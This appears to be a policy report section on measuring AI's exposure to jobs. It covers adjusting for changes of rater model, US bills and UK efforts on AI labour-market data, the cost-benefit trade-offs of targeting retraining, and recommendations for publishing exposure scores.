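Without the middle row, exposure seems to have risen by 0.12. The overlap shows that 0.08 of this comes from the change of rater and only 0.04 from the change in AI. On model A's scale, exposure rose from 0.30 to 0.34. If a law released training money once mean exposure passed 0.40, it would do so in 2027 under the unadjusted series but not under the adjusted one.

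The agency should calculate the adjustment separately for each group of occupations, because models differ more on some jobs than others. If model B rates managers 0.20 higher than model A but gives electricians the same rating, subtracting the average difference of 0.08 from both groups would leave a false rise for managers and create a false fall for electricians.

The method works only if model B bases its ratings only on the description of 2026. If it counts the abilities of later systems as available in 2026, its score for that year will be too high and the estimated progress too small. As a check, the agency can have model A rate the tasks using the 2027 description. If its score also rises by about 0.04, the result is more believable. The agency also needs continued access to the old model. Companies withdraw models, so at least one rater should be a model that the agency can download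 and keep.

Changes in definitions also make exposure indicators hard to compare over time. Skills England's 2026 update to the government's first analysis of AI exposure, from 2023, used a newer version of the British occupation codes and replaced two exposure categories with the ILO's four-point scale. A difference in measured exposure between the two editions could therefore reflect changes in AI, the codes or the scale. Publishing results for one year under both the old and new definitions would show how much the revisions affect them.

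### Proposals for monitoring AI's effect on jobs

Most of the recent American proposals would collect new data instead of relying on exposure scores. A policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, counts six bills on AI and work introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026. Their main aims are to improve data and support training. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it is likely to displace.

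The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would rely on employers. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in November 2025, and the US House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) is a version by Representative Steven Horsford. Employers would report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. As Workplace Privacy Report's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) explains, the Senate bill would at first cover listed companies and federal agencies, and the department could later add some private companies. The reports would count layoffs, new hires, retraining and unfilled posts that are "substantially" due to AI, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*

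The word "substantially" leaves much to the employer's judgment. Suppose a company loses a large customer and introduces an AI system in the same quarter, then cuts 100 jobs. It might have cut 60 of them without AI. Depending on how it reads "substantially", it could honestly attribute all 100 layoffs to AI or none. Companies may also have reasons to avoid mentioning AI, or to blame it because that can sound better to investors than blaming weak sales.

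Other bills would improve surveys. The AI DATA Act would put several existing Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys on a firm legal basis and update them to cover AI, according to Senator Kelly's office (2026). CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper want to add questions about AI to federal surveys. Experts told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that AI's biggest effect may be to change the tasks people do rather than to cause mass unemployment. Surveys could detect changes in tasks that a count of layoffs would miss.

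The US Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* offers the most scope for using exposure scores, because it covers best practices for forecasting AI's effect on the workforce. It also covers ways to give researchers secure access to individual records held by federal agencies. AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), a machine-generated summary in a database of AI legislation, adds that the bill would require data on AI adoption and disclosure of AI-related layoffs.

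The California Unemployment AI Tracker, which Equitable Growth describes, already combines exposure scores with official records. It groups people who claim unemployment insurance by the AI exposure of their work. Claims rose among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, worked in San Francisco, or worked in the technology sector. The tracker's creators caution that other changes in the economy could explain the rise.

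| Scheme | Main evidence | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Employers' reports | Changes that employers do not attribute to AI |
| AI DATA Act | Federal surveys | AI use that people do not recognise or remember |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Adoption data, forecasts and layoff reports | Effects that the chosen forecasting method leaves out |
| California Unemployment AI Tracker | Unemployment claims, grouped by exposure | Graduates who never get a first job |

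Researchers with access to payroll or tax records would still need exposure scores to decide which workers to compare, because these records contain pay and employment but not AI use. If agencies could link the records to the same workers' survey answers about AI, researchers could compare users with non-users directly. However, people who take up AI early may differ from their colleagues in other ways, which could bias the comparison.

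Britain has so far emphasised research more than reporting duties. When asked how it monitors AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs, the government cited an extra £23 million for its AI Economics Institute, according to UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026). It did not name an indicator in its answer of 30 November. The UK AI Security Institute has also run a pilot that tests productivity directly. The experimental tasks are based on widely shared O*NET work activities and need no specialist knowledge, so the results could apply to many occupations but would reveal little about the specialised parts of a lawyer's or an accountant's job.

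### False alarms and missed harm

According to GovAI, overreacting to fears of job losses could waste money, while preparing too little could leave workers without support. Which risk matters more depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how easily a government could reverse it.

Suppose 50,000 of a million workers will lose their jobs to AI within three years. A programme retrains the most exposed fifth in advance, and that group includes 20,000 of the 50,000, twice as many as random selection would reach. But 180,000 of the 200,000 places go to people who would have kept their jobs, and 30,000 people who lose theirs get no retraining.

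If one in ten choices is correct, the programme is worthwhile only when the benefit to each person who needs the help is more than ten times the cost of a place. At £1,000 a place, the programme costs £200 million. If it saves each person who needs it £12,000 in lost earnings, it saves £240 million in total. Choosing people at random would save only £120 million, so even a poor score makes the programme worthwhile. If the saving is £8,000 per person, the total is £160 million, which is less than the programme costs.

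Helping people after they lose a job avoids most false alarms, because the government can see who is out of work. It also reaches people whose occupations have low exposure scores. But the help arrives later, and a graduate who never found a first job may not qualify. Some planning must still happen in advance, because a college cannot create a three-year course as soon as people need it.

Equitable Growth argues that, without better public data, the scores give an approximation of where AI is entering the labour market and could help target government support. Without the scores, officials would probably decide where to send help based on news reports and requests from industry, and a rough ranking could well be a better guide.

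Exposure scores are also useful where their errors do little harm. A statistical office could use them to interview more people in occupations that seem exposed. If it knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly, wrong scores would make the survey less precise but would not bias its results.

Some argue for restraint because the scores look more certain than they are. Equitable Growth calls them conjecture rather than measurement and argues that policymakers need other evidence about AI's effect. In her article for IZA World of Labor, Yin opposes basing retraining or education plans on one estimate from one model, though she does not want governments to abandon exposure measures. She argues that the models may disagree because the meaning of exposure is itself uncertain, in which case better models' estimates will not converge on one correct number.

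Both positions allow the scores to guide attention, and neither supports treating them as facts about individual jobs. They differ mainly on decisions that fall between these two uses, such as which regions get training money first. Using the scores for such decisions is easiest to defend when support is cheap, the government can reverse the decision, and several raters agree. The scores are a poor basis for closing a course or denying someone help, because those mistakes are harder to undo.

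### What to publish with the scores

Each of these errors calls for specific information that would let readers detect it. A public body that uses exposure scores should publish:

- The task ratings, the exact model version, the full prompt, the date and the AI system that the rubric describes. Without these, nobody can repeat the ratings or add an overlap year later.
- Separate results from at least three models, including models from different companies and generations. An average on its own hides disagreement about levels.
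- Counts at several thresholds, such as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and at integration weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the highest and lowest counts would lead to different decisions, the headline should give the range.
- For any list of priority occupations, the number of raters that would include each one. Applicants and training providers could then see which choices depend on the model.
- Old and new results for the same year whenever the model, rubric or occupation codes change. If the old model is no longer available, the body should start a new series.
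- For combined indicators, which sources share ratings, rubrics or task lists, and how the results change when each source is left out.
- For occupation codes that a language model assigned, error rates from a new random sample that people have checked. These should cover each published group of occupations and show which groups gain or lose workers through miscoding.
- For estimated effects on employment or pay, the result with each exposure score, with and without an adjustment for remote work, and the trend before AI tools became common.

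A headline such as "Ten million jobs at risk from AI" presents a rating of tasks as a forecast of job losses and leaves out which rater was used. A more accurate version, with invented figures, would be: "Depending on which of three models does the rating, between 4 million and 10 million workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The same 3 million workers are in this group under all three models. These figures do not predict how many people will lose their jobs."
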